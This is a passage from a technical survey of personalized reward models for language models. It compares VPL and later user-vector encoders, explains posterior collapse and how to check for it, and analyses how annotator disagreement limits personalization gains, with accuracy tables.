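The encoder needed three pairs to do as well as an ideal observer does with one.

VPL's Gaussian over z can be used to choose questions automatically. Poddar and colleagues search for the set of questions whose answers have the highest mutual information with z. They sample candidate sets of Q questions, run the encoder on all 2^Q possible combinations of answers to each set, compare the resulting Gaussians, and keep the best set. With eight questions, there are 256 combinations per set. The search only has to run once after training, because every new user can get the same questions. In simulated control tasks, the chosen questions matched the performance of random ones with about half as many answers.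 Poddar and colleagues didn't test the method on language.

Their calculation treats every combination of answers as equally likely, so it could overrate a question like whether birds are nicer than rabbits in a population where everyone prefers birds. The encoder might output a very different Gaussian for someone who prefers rabbits, and the calculation would count this difference as information even though the population contains no such person.

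### The original results

The birds and rabbits come from Pets, one of two datasets on which Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with language models. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals, and two simulated users compared them. Both users liked birds best and rabbits least, but one preferred dogs to cats and the other the reverse. The context always consisted of dog–cat comparisons. The other dataset, UltraFeedback-P, has a version with two simulated users, one choosing by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and a version with four, which adds users who choose by truthfulness and by how well the answer follows instructions. The tests also included a shared reward model and the distributional model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which predicts how widely an answer's score varies across people but doesn't distinguish between individuals. The table gives accuracy in percent.

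| Data and language model | Shared model | Distributional model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.92 | 95.00 | 100 |
| Pets, dogs against cats only, GPT-2 | 63.27 | 70.62 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users, GPT-2 | 49.84 | 49.57 | 74.75 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users, Llama 2 7B | 47.17 | 49.51 | 76.41 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users, GPT-2 | 53.48 | 52.92 | 61.49 |

The 29-point gap for Llama 2 is large partly because the two-user version contains only the roughly 4,000 pairs on which the users disagree, so a model that doesn't know the user can't do better than chance on average. This selection also makes the users easy to identify, since each question in the context separates them. Most of VPL's remaining errors probably come from misjudging helpfulness and honesty from the text. On a dataset with only the honesty user, the shared model got 77.04% and VPL 77.16%,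 which suggests that VPL with two users was already close to the ceiling. This result also shows that the encoder does no harm when there is nothing to personalize.

The gain shrinks to eight points with four users. Poddar and colleagues removed only the pairs on which all four agreed, so two of the users may still give the same answer to a question in the context.

None of these tests measured accuracy for kinds of users absent from training, as Barreto and colleagues point out for VPL. New users also had to answer questions from a fixed pool, much like a survey. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They used simulated users because no large dataset of diverse real preferences existed.

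### Wrong answers in the context

People make mistakes and change their minds, so Poddar and colleagues also flipped some of the context labels at test time. VPL still beat the shared model with 25% of the labels flipped. At 50% its advantage disappeared, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about the user's preferences.

Longer contexts were more robust to flipped answers. Suppose each question separates two kinds of user perfectly, and a quarter of the answers are flipped. Taking the majority answer, with ties broken at random, identifies the user correctly 75% of the time with two answers and 93% of the time with eight. The test covers only random errors by users of kinds seen in training, and a consistent user whose tastes differ from everyone's in the training data is a harder case for an encoder.

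### Scores from different users are not on one scale

Labels don't determine the level of a user's scores, and they may not determine the scale either. This matters when finding the answers on which users differ most and when training a single policy on everyone's rewards.

Poddar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two reward functions, one scoring a pair of options 100 and 50, the other scoring them 50 and 0. As they say, both predict the same choices. But in both, the first option scores 50 more than the second, so the functions differ by a shift, not a change of scale.

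Labels can leave the scale of a user's rewards nearly undetermined. Suppose a user always prefers the first of two answers. Scores of 5 and 0 give that choice a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007, while scores of 10 and 0 give it a probability of 0.99995 and a loss of 0.00005. The labels are hardly enough to distinguish the two pairs of scores, although the second difference is twice the first. The difference at the end of training then depends on penalties and on when training stopped. The same is true of the simulated workers of Li and colleagues who always prefer the shorter summary, for whom the true difference in reward is infinite.

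For less consistent users, the labels do fix the scale. If someone picks the first answer 73% of the time, its reward is 1 higher than the second answer's. This gap measures how predictable the choice is, not necessarily how much the person cares. If one policy trains on rewards from both a consistent user and a less consistent one, the consistent user's rewards vary five or ten times as much and can dominate the training.

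The average win probability that Poddar and colleagues substitute for the raw score is

r′(y, z) = average over y′ in C of σ(r(y, z) − r(y′, z)),

where C is a fixed sample of options from the data, 1,000 in their experiments. Suppose user A's raw scores for three options are 10, 5 and 0, and user B's are 2, 1 and 0. Both rank the options the same way, but A's scores spread over a range five times as wide.

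| Option | A's raw score | B's raw score | A's average win probability | B's average win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.806 |
| Middle | 5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.194 |

A's range is now only 1.6 times B's. Adding a constant to all the scores has no effect, because the formula uses only their differences. However, once an option beats nearly everything in C, its score can't rise much further, so the new scores barely separate a good option from an outstanding one.

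They also tried dividing each user's scores by the average score, which failed badly in the maze-navigation task. In their example of what can go wrong, dividing 100 and 50 by their average gives 1.33 and 0.67, while dividing 50 and 0 by their average gives 2 and 0, so a meaningless shift of 50 points triples the gap between the scaled scores. Dividing by the largest score worked tolerably in the maze and about as well as win probabilities in a robot-arm task.

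All of these tests used simulated control problems. For a language model, C would have to contain alternative answers to the same prompt, since Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts aren't comparable either. A developer would therefore need a new set of alternatives for every prompt.

### Encoders since VPL

Later designs also infer the user vector from labelled pairs but change how they combine the pairs, which prior they use, or how the vector affects the score.

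The encoder of Kobalczyk and colleagues was developed at about the same time as VPL and is simpler. It passes each labelled pair through a network, averages the results, and passes the average through a second network, which outputs a single vector instead of a Gaussian. They trained it with zero to ten pairs per user, so it can also handle someone with no labels. On UltraFeedback pairs where helpfulness and honesty conflict, it performed nearly as well with ten labelled pairs as separate models trained for each type of user.

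Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the fact that every set of labels has an opposite. They swap the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's pairs to create an imaginary user with reversed preferences. When VPL worked on the Pets data, the encoder's mean for the imaginary user came out close to −μ, with nearly the same variance. Their method adds a loss that encourages this mirroring. If cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, the loss is

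½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + ½η(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

with a weight η to balance the two parts. It is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point the same way. They then reshape the Gaussian through a series of invertible steps, so that the distribution can have several peaks. Finally, they let z modulate the answer's representation, with a stronger effect when the labels give a clear signal about the user, where VPL simply joins the two. All this added less than 2% to the training time.

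The mirroring covers every pair, including those on which all real users agree. The imaginary opposite of someone who likes accurate answers likes inaccurate ones, so z may partly encode a distinction that no real user makes. That drawback may be acceptable because the mirroring ensures that the labels affect z.

Lee and colleagues turn each labelled pair into its own Gaussian and combine them by precision, the inverse of the variance:

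μ_u = Σ μ_i σ_i⁻² / Σ σ_i⁻² and σ_u² = 1 / Σ σ_i⁻².

If one pair gives a mean of 1 with variance 0.5 and another gives −1 with variance 2, the combined mean is 0.6, whereas a plain average would be 0. The model also learns a set of shared Gaussians, each tied to one basis reward function. The closer a user's Gaussian is to a shared one, the more weight that reward function gets. The prior is a mixture of the shared Gaussians, so it pulls the user's Gaussian toward the learned kinds of preference instead of a single centre.

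The model also shrinks the predicted lead when the reward functions disagree about a pair. If two equally weighted functions give leads of 4 and −2, the mean lead is 1 and the variance is 9. The model divides the mean lead by √(1 + π × 9/8), which gives 0.47, and the predicted probability falls from 0.73 to 0.62.

The table compares this model with others on people who weren't in the training data. PersonalLLM is a benchmark of simulated users, and its column shows the version with the most diverse preferences. The TL;DR column shows results for training with 150 labels per user. LoRe fits a new user's weights by gradient descent. All the models use a small language model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters.

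| Model | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 90.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 86.9 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | 95.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

VPL did worse than the shared model on all three datasets, and LoRe did worse on two. Inferring a vector from a few labels can therefore be worse than not personalizing. The new model's lead over the shared one is large for the simulated users but only 1.4 points on PRISM, where the shared model's accuracy varied by 0.9 points between runs.

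The mixture prior seems to matter more than the weighting by precision. Replacing the mixture with a standard Gaussian lowered the score by 3.7 points on PersonalLLM and 1.3 on PRISM, while replacing the weighted combination with a plain average lowered it by 0.1 and 1.0. Lee and colleagues also present σ_u as a measure of how varied a person's preferences are, but the formula for σ_u² doesn't contain the means, so whether two pairs agree or point in opposite directions has no effect on how much they narrow the estimate. σ_u can reflect variety only through the variances that the encoder assigns to each pair separately.

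*P-GenRM* (2026) gives new users with few labels a prior based on user prototypes. These prototypes start as the centres of groups of similar preferences, and training then refines them. The method encodes each past choice using the question and the difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to federated learning, in which people's labels stay on their own devices. It also changes how z affects the prediction. A linear layer turns z into an adjustment for each of the two options, which the model adds to its ordinary preference for that option. The adjustments don't cancel, but they are the same for every question, so they can show that someone tends to pick option A, but not that they like short answers, unless A is always the short one.

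## When the reward model ignores the user vector

A reward model can have an encoder that infers a vector for each user and still score answers as if all users had the same preferences. This failure is called posterior collapse. The posterior is the distribution over user vectors that the encoder infers from a person's labels. When it collapses, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every user and the scoring network learns to ignore the vector, which leaves a single shared reward model. Researchers already knew the problem from variational autoencoders, from which VPL takes its objective. Kim and Kim say they are the first to report it in preference learning.

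### How the vector loses its signal

VPL's loss includes a KL term, weighted by β, that is zero when the user vector carries no information. An informative vector increases this term, so it lowers the total loss only if it improves predictions enough to offset the increase.

At β = 1, using the user vector can't lower the prediction loss by more than it raises the KL term. In the example of the ten summary readers, a shared model's loss is 0.61 nats per label (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), and a vector that identified every reader perfectly would remove all of it. But telling the two kinds of reader apart takes 0.61 nats of information, and the average KL divergence is always at least as large as the information the vector carries. The same limit holds for any population if the objective includes the KL term once for every predicted label. If the objective includes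 it once for every n labels from the same person, the effect is the same as dividing β by n, so collapse is more likely when there are few labels per user.

Developers therefore set β far below 1. Kim and Kim tried values from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ with user vectors of 1,024 entries. Even if every entry had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence would be about 840, and at β = 3 × 10⁻⁶ it would add only 0.0025 to the loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 for 50/50 predictions. A penalty that small can't outweigh a real gain in prediction, yet the user vectors collapsed in many of their VPL runs.

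The way training proceeds probably explains the rest. The gradient from the labels reaches the encoder only through the scoring network, and its size depends on how strongly the scores respond to the vector. Early in training the vector is mostly noise, while the text is useful from the first step. The network learns from the text and responds less and less to the vector, so the encoder receives almost no gradient from the labels. Then even a tiny KL term dominates the encoder's updates and pushes every mean to 0 and every standard deviation to 1. Kim and Kim's training curves fit this account, since the encoder's outputs carried some signal at first and then drifted to those values.

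Researchers have proposed two explanations for why the reward model ignores the user vector. The first is that the encoder is unstable, because labels are noisy and a person's choices about long texts are hard to compress into one vector. The second is that the scoring network is capable enough to predict choices well from the prompt and answer alone. The second explanation holds only for choices on which people agree, because the text doesn't reveal who is reading it.

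### The swapped user

In an ordinary reward head, flipping all of a person's labels flips the sign of the best-fitting user vector e_u. The score difference between two answers is e_u · (h1 − h2), so swapping the chosen and rejected answers has the same effect on the loss as replacing e_u with −e_u. Similarly, if an encoder takes the labels as input, flipping them should change the sign of its mean but leave its variance, which measures uncertainty, the same.

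In Kim and Kim's swap test on the Pets data, VPL showed this mirroring with Llama 3.2 3B. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder gave a user and that user's opposite the same mean and variance, so reversing the labels did not change its output.

The mirroring loss gives a collapsed encoder the full penalty for its means. However, it depends only on the angle between the means, so values of 0.001 and −0.001 satisfy it perfectly. The loss can't by itself make the user vector large enough to noticeably affect the scoring network's output.

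The second component is the flow, the chain of invertible steps that reshapes the encoder's Gaussian. Besides the mean and variance, the encoder outputs a context vector c, and it outputs c_swap for the swapped labels. Kim and Kim split the context into

c_d = ½(c − c_swap) and c_s = ½(c + c_swap).

The first part changes sign when the labels are reversed, and the second does not. If c is (3, 1) and c_swap is (−1, 1), then c_d is (2, 0) and c_s is (1, 1). Each step of the flow computes

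z_k = m(z_{k−1}, c_d) + s(z_{k−1}, c_s) × z_{k−1},

entry by entry, where m and s are small networks that output a shift and a scale. Suppose z starts at 1, the shift is 0.5 and the scale is 2, so the step gives 2.5. For the swapped user, z starts at −1, and if the shift becomes −0.5 and the scale stays at 2, the step gives −2.5. An ordinary flow feeds all of c to both networks. Its scale could then be 3 for the swapped user, which would give −3.5 and break the symmetry.

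The split doesn't guarantee the symmetry, because m need not return exactly the opposite shift when c_d changes sign. Kim and Kim prove that their upper bound on the error is lower with the split than without it, but the error itself may not be lower.

The third component is a layer that uses z to compute a scale γ and a shift b for h, the representation of the prompt and answer, and outputs γ × h + b. Even if only a linear reward head followed, γ would affect which answer gets the higher reward because it multiplies the answer's representation, while b would cancel in the comparison. Kim and Kim expect a weaker effect when labels are unclear, but the layer doesn't enforce this, since it receives z without a separate measure of uncertainty.

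### Accuracy and active units

Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units, using a threshold of 0.005 for the variance across users. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over three runs at β = 3 × 10⁻⁶, on versions of UltraFeedback with two and four types of simulated user.

| Data and language model | Shared model, accuracy | VPL, accuracy | VPL, active units | Kim and Kim, accuracy | Kim and Kim, active units |
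|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, Llama 3.2 3B | 62.25 | 62.37 | 88.2 | 63.28 | 93.1 |
| Two types, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.59 | 62.66 | 91.1 | 63.71 | 97.1 |
| Four types, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.07 | 57.03 | 0 | 61.56 | 82.3 |
| Four types, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.40 | 57.14 | 0 | 62.21 | 96.2 |

With four types, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of β, and its accuracy matched the shared model's. Kim and Kim's method gained between four and five points with four types, but only about one point with two.

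VPL fails differently in the two-type rows. About 90% of the units in its vector varied from user to user, but it predicted no better than the shared model. The encoder was passing on something about the labels that the scoring network either ignored or couldn't use. A low count of active units can therefore reveal a collapsed vector, but a high count doesn't mean that the vector helps. Kim and Kim state in their conference slides that VPL collapses at every β they tested, but by their own measure this is true only with four types.

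At the smallest β, 3 × 10⁻⁷, VPL had no active units with two types either, although the pull toward the prior was weakest there. Perhaps the standard deviations shrank so much that the means could vary by amounts too small to pass the threshold. Accuracy was again no better than the shared model's.

On Pets, their method scored 100% with both language models. VPL scored 99.67% with the smaller model and 75.33% with the larger, compared with 60.74% for the shared model. So the vector in the larger model's runs must have carried some information, even though the swap test had shown no response to the labels.

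Kim and Kim also tested the method with components removed, using four user types. With the 8B model, adding only the mirroring loss left VPL at 57.18% accuracy with no active units, and adding only the flow gave 59.10%. Combining the flow with either the mirroring loss or the modulating layer gave about 62.1%, almost as much as all three together, so the mirroring loss seems unnecessary in the larger model. In the 3B model, however, dropping it from the full method lowered accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%. Replacing the split flow with an ordinary one lowered accuracy by about two points in both models.

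When Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels, the full method still reached 61.41% with the 3B model, compared with 58.08% without the modulating layer. However, the gain over the shared model shrank to 1.2 points when users supplied only two to four labelled pairs, which is when a service most needs an encoder.

### When the labels stay on each user's device

The same problem is worse in the federated version of VPL. Each person's device trains only on that person's few comparisons, so the prediction loss does little to counteract the KL term. The device also has no access to other people's vectors, and a standard Gaussian prior pulls every user's vector toward the same centre. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) changes both the prior and the loss.

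The new prior is a mixture of the distributions inferred for other users in the previous training round. The server sends each device their means and variances, 256 bytes per user, and the device learns how much weight to give each distribution. This reduces the KL penalty on vectors that are far from the average. Under a standard Gaussian, a one-entry vector with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 has a penalty of 4.5 nats. Under an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at 3 and −3, the penalty is about 0.7 nats. But if everyone's vectors have already collapsed, the mixture is also concentrated around zero and does nothing to move them away from it.

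The separation loss supplies that reason. The server sorts users' mean vectors into two groups of equal size and assigns each group a prototype, a learned vector that marks its place. The loss is

|z − p|² + γ |PPᵀ − I|²,

where p is the user's prototype, P holds both prototypes as rows, and I is the identity matrix. The first term pulls users toward their group's prototype, and the second keeps the prototypes at right angles to each other. The method also caps the variance the encoder can output. For the smaller of the two language models tested, it hides the model's own preference between the two answers on half the training steps, so that the vector has to carry the prediction.

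The researchers divided HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, so that half the users had only helpfulness comparisons and half had only harmlessness comparisons. They then tuned a language model for each user's vector and asked GPT-4o whether its answers beat those of the untuned model. With ten users and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the win rate rose from 66.8% with plain federated VPL to 73.2% with the new method on helpfulness, and from 89.2% to 96.3% on harmlessness. In a test on people who weren't in training, the new method won 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons, while federated VPL won 49.3%, about as often as the shared methods.

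Plots of the vectors show the two groups mixed together under plain VPL and clearly separated under the new method. The loss partly causes this separation by pulling every user's vector toward one of two distant points. On users it had trained on, plain VPL beat the shared methods by about nine points on helpfulness, so its vectors may hold more information about users than the plots suggest. In the published training algorithm, the encoder takes as input the chosen and rejected answers from the same comparison whose label the model then predicts, so the vector could pass along the label itself instead of the person's preferences. The win rates are based on at most 30 answers per evaluation, too few to settle differences of a few points.

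### Reversed labels in the prompt

Some personalized reward models have no user vector and instead read a person's past comparisons as text in the prompt, with the responses labeled "chosen" and "rejected". These models can fail in a similar way. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reversed those labels and checked whether the models' predictions on new pairs changed. The test included only pairs the model had originally predicted correctly, and only reversals that should change the user's choice under the rules of the simulated data. A model that understood the labels would change its prediction every time, but the trained models did so in 14% of cases.

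These models did use the text. On the two-type data, adding past comparisons raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on the training pairs from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. The network seems to have used the past comparisons to recognise training examples, without learning which answers the person liked. Poddar and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem by showing each label several times with different contexts, whereas Wang and colleagues appear to have drawn one context per label. Adding an instruction to attend to the "chosen" and "rejected" labels barely raised the rate of changed predictions with two types, and lowered it from 21% to 8% with four.

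Wang and colleagues' remedy is to write the labels into the network's weights. For each past pair, the program adds

η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

to a weight matrix, where k⁺ and k⁻ are internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a vector derived from the reward head, and η is a step size. Reversing the labels exchanges k⁺ and k⁻, so the total change to the matrix turns into its exact opposite. Kim and Kim's loss only encourages this symmetry, while here it follows from the formula. In tests, reversed labels changed 78% of the predictions. The figure isn't 100% because the shared part of the network still has a say. If it favours an answer by 1 and the user's labels add 0.5, the lead is 1.5, and reversing the labels only reduces it to 0.5. Accuracy on new two-type pairs reached 75.4%.

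Their comparison table also includes an independent test of the encoders, using models of about 0.5 and 1 billion weights and four labelled pairs per user. On data with two user types and only contested pairs, VPL scored about 50%, like the shared model. Poddar and colleagues had reported 74.75% for VPL on the same kind of data, using GPT-2 and eight pairs. Kim and Kim's method scored 52.7% and 50.6% on the two-type data, and beat the shared model by less than a percentage point on data with four types. The smaller models and shorter contexts may account for the difference, but success in the original experiments does not guarantee that either encoder will work in other settings.

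### Checks on a trained model

The easiest check is to score the same two answers for many users. If the scores are identical across users, the model is ignoring the vector. If one answer's score varies, that proves little, because the vector may raise or lower both answers' scores equally, which doesn't change which one the model prefers. The difference between the two scores is more useful to compare across users, especially on pairs that real users judged differently.

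Shuffling user ids is a more direct test. The developer gives each person someone else's vector and measures how far held-out accuracy falls. If it doesn't fall, the vectors carry nothing specific to the person. The shuffle has to come after training, because otherwise user 4's choices train the row labelled user 9 throughout, and the model fits just as well. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, also swap only between users with similar amounts of activity, since activity itself affects the vectors.

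A fall in accuracy when user vectors are shuffled doesn't prove that personalization helps, because a network can depend on the right vector even if the vector doesn't improve its accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tested short-video recommenders that give each user personal weights on picture, sound and text. In one design, swapping the weights lowered the score by 4.64 points, but even before the swap the design scored 0.69 points lower than a model with one set of weights for everybody. So the shuffle test needs a second comparison, with a separately trained shared model.

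Shuffling vectors between users is a less clean test when an encoder infers the vector from past choices, because another person's choices usually concern other topics. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using a model that sorts news articles into categories and compresses each user's article history into eight vectors.

| History given to the model | Accuracy (%) |
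|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4 |
| A similar user's | 75.8 |
| None, though the model was trained with histories | 74.5 |
| A random user's | 69.2 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1 |

In the fairest comparison, with the model trained without histories, the user's own history adds 2.3 points. Swapping in a random user's history makes the gain look like ten points. For people who weren't in training, their own history beat a similar user's by 0.65 points, which is within the noise. These results concern news categories, but the same problem should arise whenever a reward model's encoder reads a person's earlier prompts.

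Developers can also count active units, or compare the model's predictions using the inferred vector with its predictions using a random vector drawn from the prior. Kim and Kim ran the second test on collapsed VPL models and found almost no difference. If a check finds nothing, developers can plant an artificial preference in the data to see whether the method could have found a real one of that strength.

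### Vectors without a KL term

A lookup table has no KL term pushing its rows to carry no user information, but the reward model can still ignore them. In the linear concatenation design, for example, the user term cancels. A penalty on user offsets can have a similar effect to the KL term, because it is smallest when every offset is zero. Even without a penalty, the gradient for a row depends on how strongly the network responds to it, so the rows may stay near their initial values if the network learns mostly from the text.

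Counting active units won't reveal that a reward model ignores the user vector. Li and colleagues initialize the rows of their user embedding table with the vectors of random words, so the rows may differ whether or not the network uses them. Shuffling user ids does reveal the problem when the vectors come from a table.

The clearest evidence of failure comes from Choi and colleagues' simulations, where users differ by design. With eight or sixteen labels per user, adding a learned row as an extra token hardly improved on having no user vector. Li and colleagues' rows, with thousands of labels each, worked very well for their simulated workers. The number of labels per row seems to matter more than the absence of a KL term.

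*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* includes a version of the shuffle test that compares a reward direction fitted to each user with one fitted to another, randomly chosen user. On two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference in held-out accuracy was about zero. On synthetic users with planted tastes, the user's own direction was 40 points more accurate.

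A shortage of labels doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because on Community Alignment the personal terms added nothing even for the 37 users with at least 250 pairs. For new users with five pairs each, fitting offsets was 1.2 points worse than using the shared direction. The method can detect strong differences, since it recovered the opposed tastes that the researchers planted in PRISM's embeddings.

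This looks the same as collapse because a shared model predicts just as well, but the cause may be different. Real users may differ less than the simulated ones, or differ in ways that the frozen embeddings don't preserve.

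## How the gain depends on how much annotators disagree

A user vector can improve predictions only on pairs where people prefer different answers, and only if each person's choices are consistent enough for a model to learn. In their work on language-model agents, Zhang and colleagues derive the largest possible gain on one pair of answers. If z_u is the probability that user u prefers the first answer and E is the average over users, knowing the user raises the best possible accuracy from max(E[z_u], 1 − E[z_u]) to E[max(z_u, 1 − z_u)].

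Suppose the users fall into two opposed camps. The smaller camp is a share m of the users, and everyone follows their own camp's taste with probability c. The gain from knowing the user is then

m(2c − 1).

For the ten summary readers, the gain is 0.3, and it falls to 0.24 if everyone goes against their own taste one time in ten. The maximum gain is 0.5, which requires an even split and perfect consistency. If c, the probability that a person follows their own taste, is 0.5, people choose at random, so they disagree often but a user vector provides no gain.

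Dong and colleagues measured the gain by running eight methods on three datasets that differ in how much their users disagree, with Llama 2 7B as the base model.

### Two simulated populations and five real workers

P-SOUPS has six simulated users, and GPT-4 labelled pairs of answers according to a written profile for each. The users form three opposed pairs, which differ in the expertise, amount of information or style they prefer. For example, one user prefers concise answers and the opposite user prefers informative ones.

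Personal-LLM has eight simulated users. Each is an existing reward model, and the user's choice is whichever answer that model scores higher. The real users are the five Reddit TL;DR workers who labelled the most summary comparisons.

Dong and colleagues call a pair contested if users don't all make the same choice, and highly contested if at least 30% of users differ from the majority. They count someone as a minority user if the majority vote matches that user's own choices less than 50% of the time.

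| Measure | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 simulated | 5 real |
| Contested pairs | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Highly contested pairs | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Users' agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Consistency of each user | Perfect | Perfect | Unknown |

P-SOUPS was designed to contain disagreement. If opposed profiles always choose opposite answers, the six votes split three to three on every pair, and the majority vote has to be decided at random. Agreement of 51% to 59% is close to the 50% expected by chance.

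Personal-LLM looks almost as contested, but on 71% of its pairs only one or two of the eight users dissent. Much of the dissent comes from user 8, who agrees with the majority on only a third of the pairs.

The TL;DR figures probably overstate how similar the workers are. If the majority vote includes the worker's own label, each of five workers choosing at random would still match the majority 69% of the time.

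Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgments, so they couldn't measure how consistent the workers are. They guess that consistency is no higher than 0.9, the top of the range that researchers consider desirable for survey answers. They call the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the users' consistency the room for personalization. If the majority vote is used as the shared model, this gap is 41 to 49 points per user on P-SOUPS and only 3 to 9 points on TL;DR. On Personal-LLM it ranges from 7 points for the most typical user to 67 for user 8.

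A trained shared model does worse than the majority vote, however, reaching only 64% on TL;DR. Most of the gap between 64% and 90% comes from misjudging summaries, which a user vector can't fix.

### Accuracy of the eight methods

The comparison includes two models without personalization. One is a pretrained reward model used as is, and the other is a shared model fine-tuned on the pooled labels. The id-as-text model includes the user's id in its prompt. Another method trains a separate model for each user. P-RM and VPL use user vectors. Group preference optimization (GPO) trains a small extra network that reads embeddings of a person's past comparisons. Retrieval puts the user's three most similar past comparisons into a language model's prompt and asks it to choose.

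The table gives accuracy in percent at three training set sizes. The sizes appear to be totals across all users, so 1,000 samples would give each P-SOUPS profile about 167 labels.

| Method | P-SOUPS: 1,000 / 10,000 / 50,000 | Personal-LLM: 1,000 / 10,000 / 100,000 | TL;DR: 1,000 / 10,000 / 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no further training | 51 / 51 / 51 | 62 / 62 / 62 | 65 / 65 / 65 |
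| Retrieval | 50 / 50 / 48 | 50 / 49 / 51 | 48 / 49 / 49 |
| Shared | 50 / 50 / 49 | 68 / 73 / 74 | 59 / 60 / 64 |
| Id as text | 51 / 50 / 50 | 71 / 72 / 72 | 59 / 59 / 61 |
| One model per user | 74 / 79 / 80 | 74 / 81 / 86 | 56 / 61 / 62 |
| VPL | 57 / 54 / 62 | 68 / 72 / 74 | 60 / 63 / 64 |
| GPO | 49 / 50 / 51 | 72 / 75 / 81 | 50 / 59 / 59 |
| P-RM | 55 / 83 / 86 | 74 / 82 / 88 | 57 / 66 / 68 |

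With 10,000 samples or more, P-RM is the most accurate method on all three datasets. With the most data, it beats one model per user by 6 points on P-SOUPS and TL;DR and by 2 on Personal-LLM. It beats the shared model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. The datasets fall in the same order when ranked by their share of contested pairs.

Dong and colleagues report a largest difference between methods of 36%, which matches the gap between P-RM and the id-as-text model on P-SOUPS. They call all methods except retrieval comparable on TL;DR, although P-RM scored nine points higher than GPO. Only P-RM did better there than the pretrained reward model, which scored 65% with no labels from these workers.

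The amount of disagreement doesn't fully explain why P-RM gained so little on TL;DR. Two of the five workers dissent on 27% of pairs and one dissents on another 22%, so the average worker departs from the majority on about 15% of pairs. The same calculation gives between 15% and 26% for Personal-LLM. Dissent is therefore at most moderately higher on Personal-LLM, but the gain is more than three times as large. The factor 2c − 1 may account for this. The simulated users never contradict themselves, so a model can in principle learn all of their dissent, while some of the workers' dissent consists of mistakes and close calls. The datasets also differ in size and in how hard the answers are to judge, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of consistency.

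### Why the id in the text taught the model nothing

On P-SOUPS, the model given user ids as text stayed at chance however many labels it got. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the method's limits in modelling strong disagreement, but this mostly restates the failure. A likely cause is that users' opposing labels cancel out early in training.

Suppose user A prefers more informative answers, user B prefers less informative ones, and both label a pair in which one answer is more informative by one unit. Let the model's reward for each unit of information be w + v × a_u, where a_u is the network's internal representation of the user's id. If w and v start at zero, the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and A's label pushes w up exactly as much as B's label pushes it down. The push on v is proportional to a_A − a_B, which is tiny because a language model is unlikely to represent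 "user 1" and "user 2" very differently at this stage. The model therefore can't learn the preferences from the answers alone or the ids alone, and it can barely learn them from the two combined.

With P-RM, the gradient on w cancels in the same way. But each user's token vectors are trainable and start from the vectors of different random words, so training can move them further apart. Dong and colleagues trained the id-as-text model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which normally leaves the token vectors frozen.

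The same cancellation may also explain why P-RM got only 55% on P-SOUPS with 1,000 samples, against 74% for one model per user. A separate model is never trained on labels that contradict each other. The shared network helped only after each profile had supplied well over a thousand labels, although the usual argument for sharing is that it helps most when each person has few.

Li and colleagues also trained P-DPO on the six P-SOUPS profiles and had GPT-4 judge the answers on behalf of each profile. On average, GPT-4 preferred P-DPO's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model in 91% of comparisons and to those of the starting model in 89%. P-DPO still won 70% of comparisons when the starting model had the profile's description in its prompt. GPT-4 also wrote the training labels, so these win rates measure agreement with GPT-4's reading of each profile.

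### The user who disagrees with everyone else

Dong and colleagues also report accuracy for each user in Personal-LLM, apparently from the runs with 10,000 samples. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, for user 8 with the average for the other seven users.

| Method | Users 1–7, average | User 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no further training | 65 | 40 |
| Shared | 77 | 35 |
| Id as text | 79 | 36 |
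| One model per user | 82 | 71 |
| GPO | 71 | 81 |
| P-RM | 88 | 57 |

The shared model is right about user 8 roughly as often as user 8 agrees with the majority. P-RM raises this accuracy from 35% to 57%. A model trained on user 8's labels alone is still 14 points more accurate, because a shared network helps people who resemble other users and user 8 doesn't. For six of the other seven users, P-RM beats a model trained only on that user's labels, by as much as 15 points.

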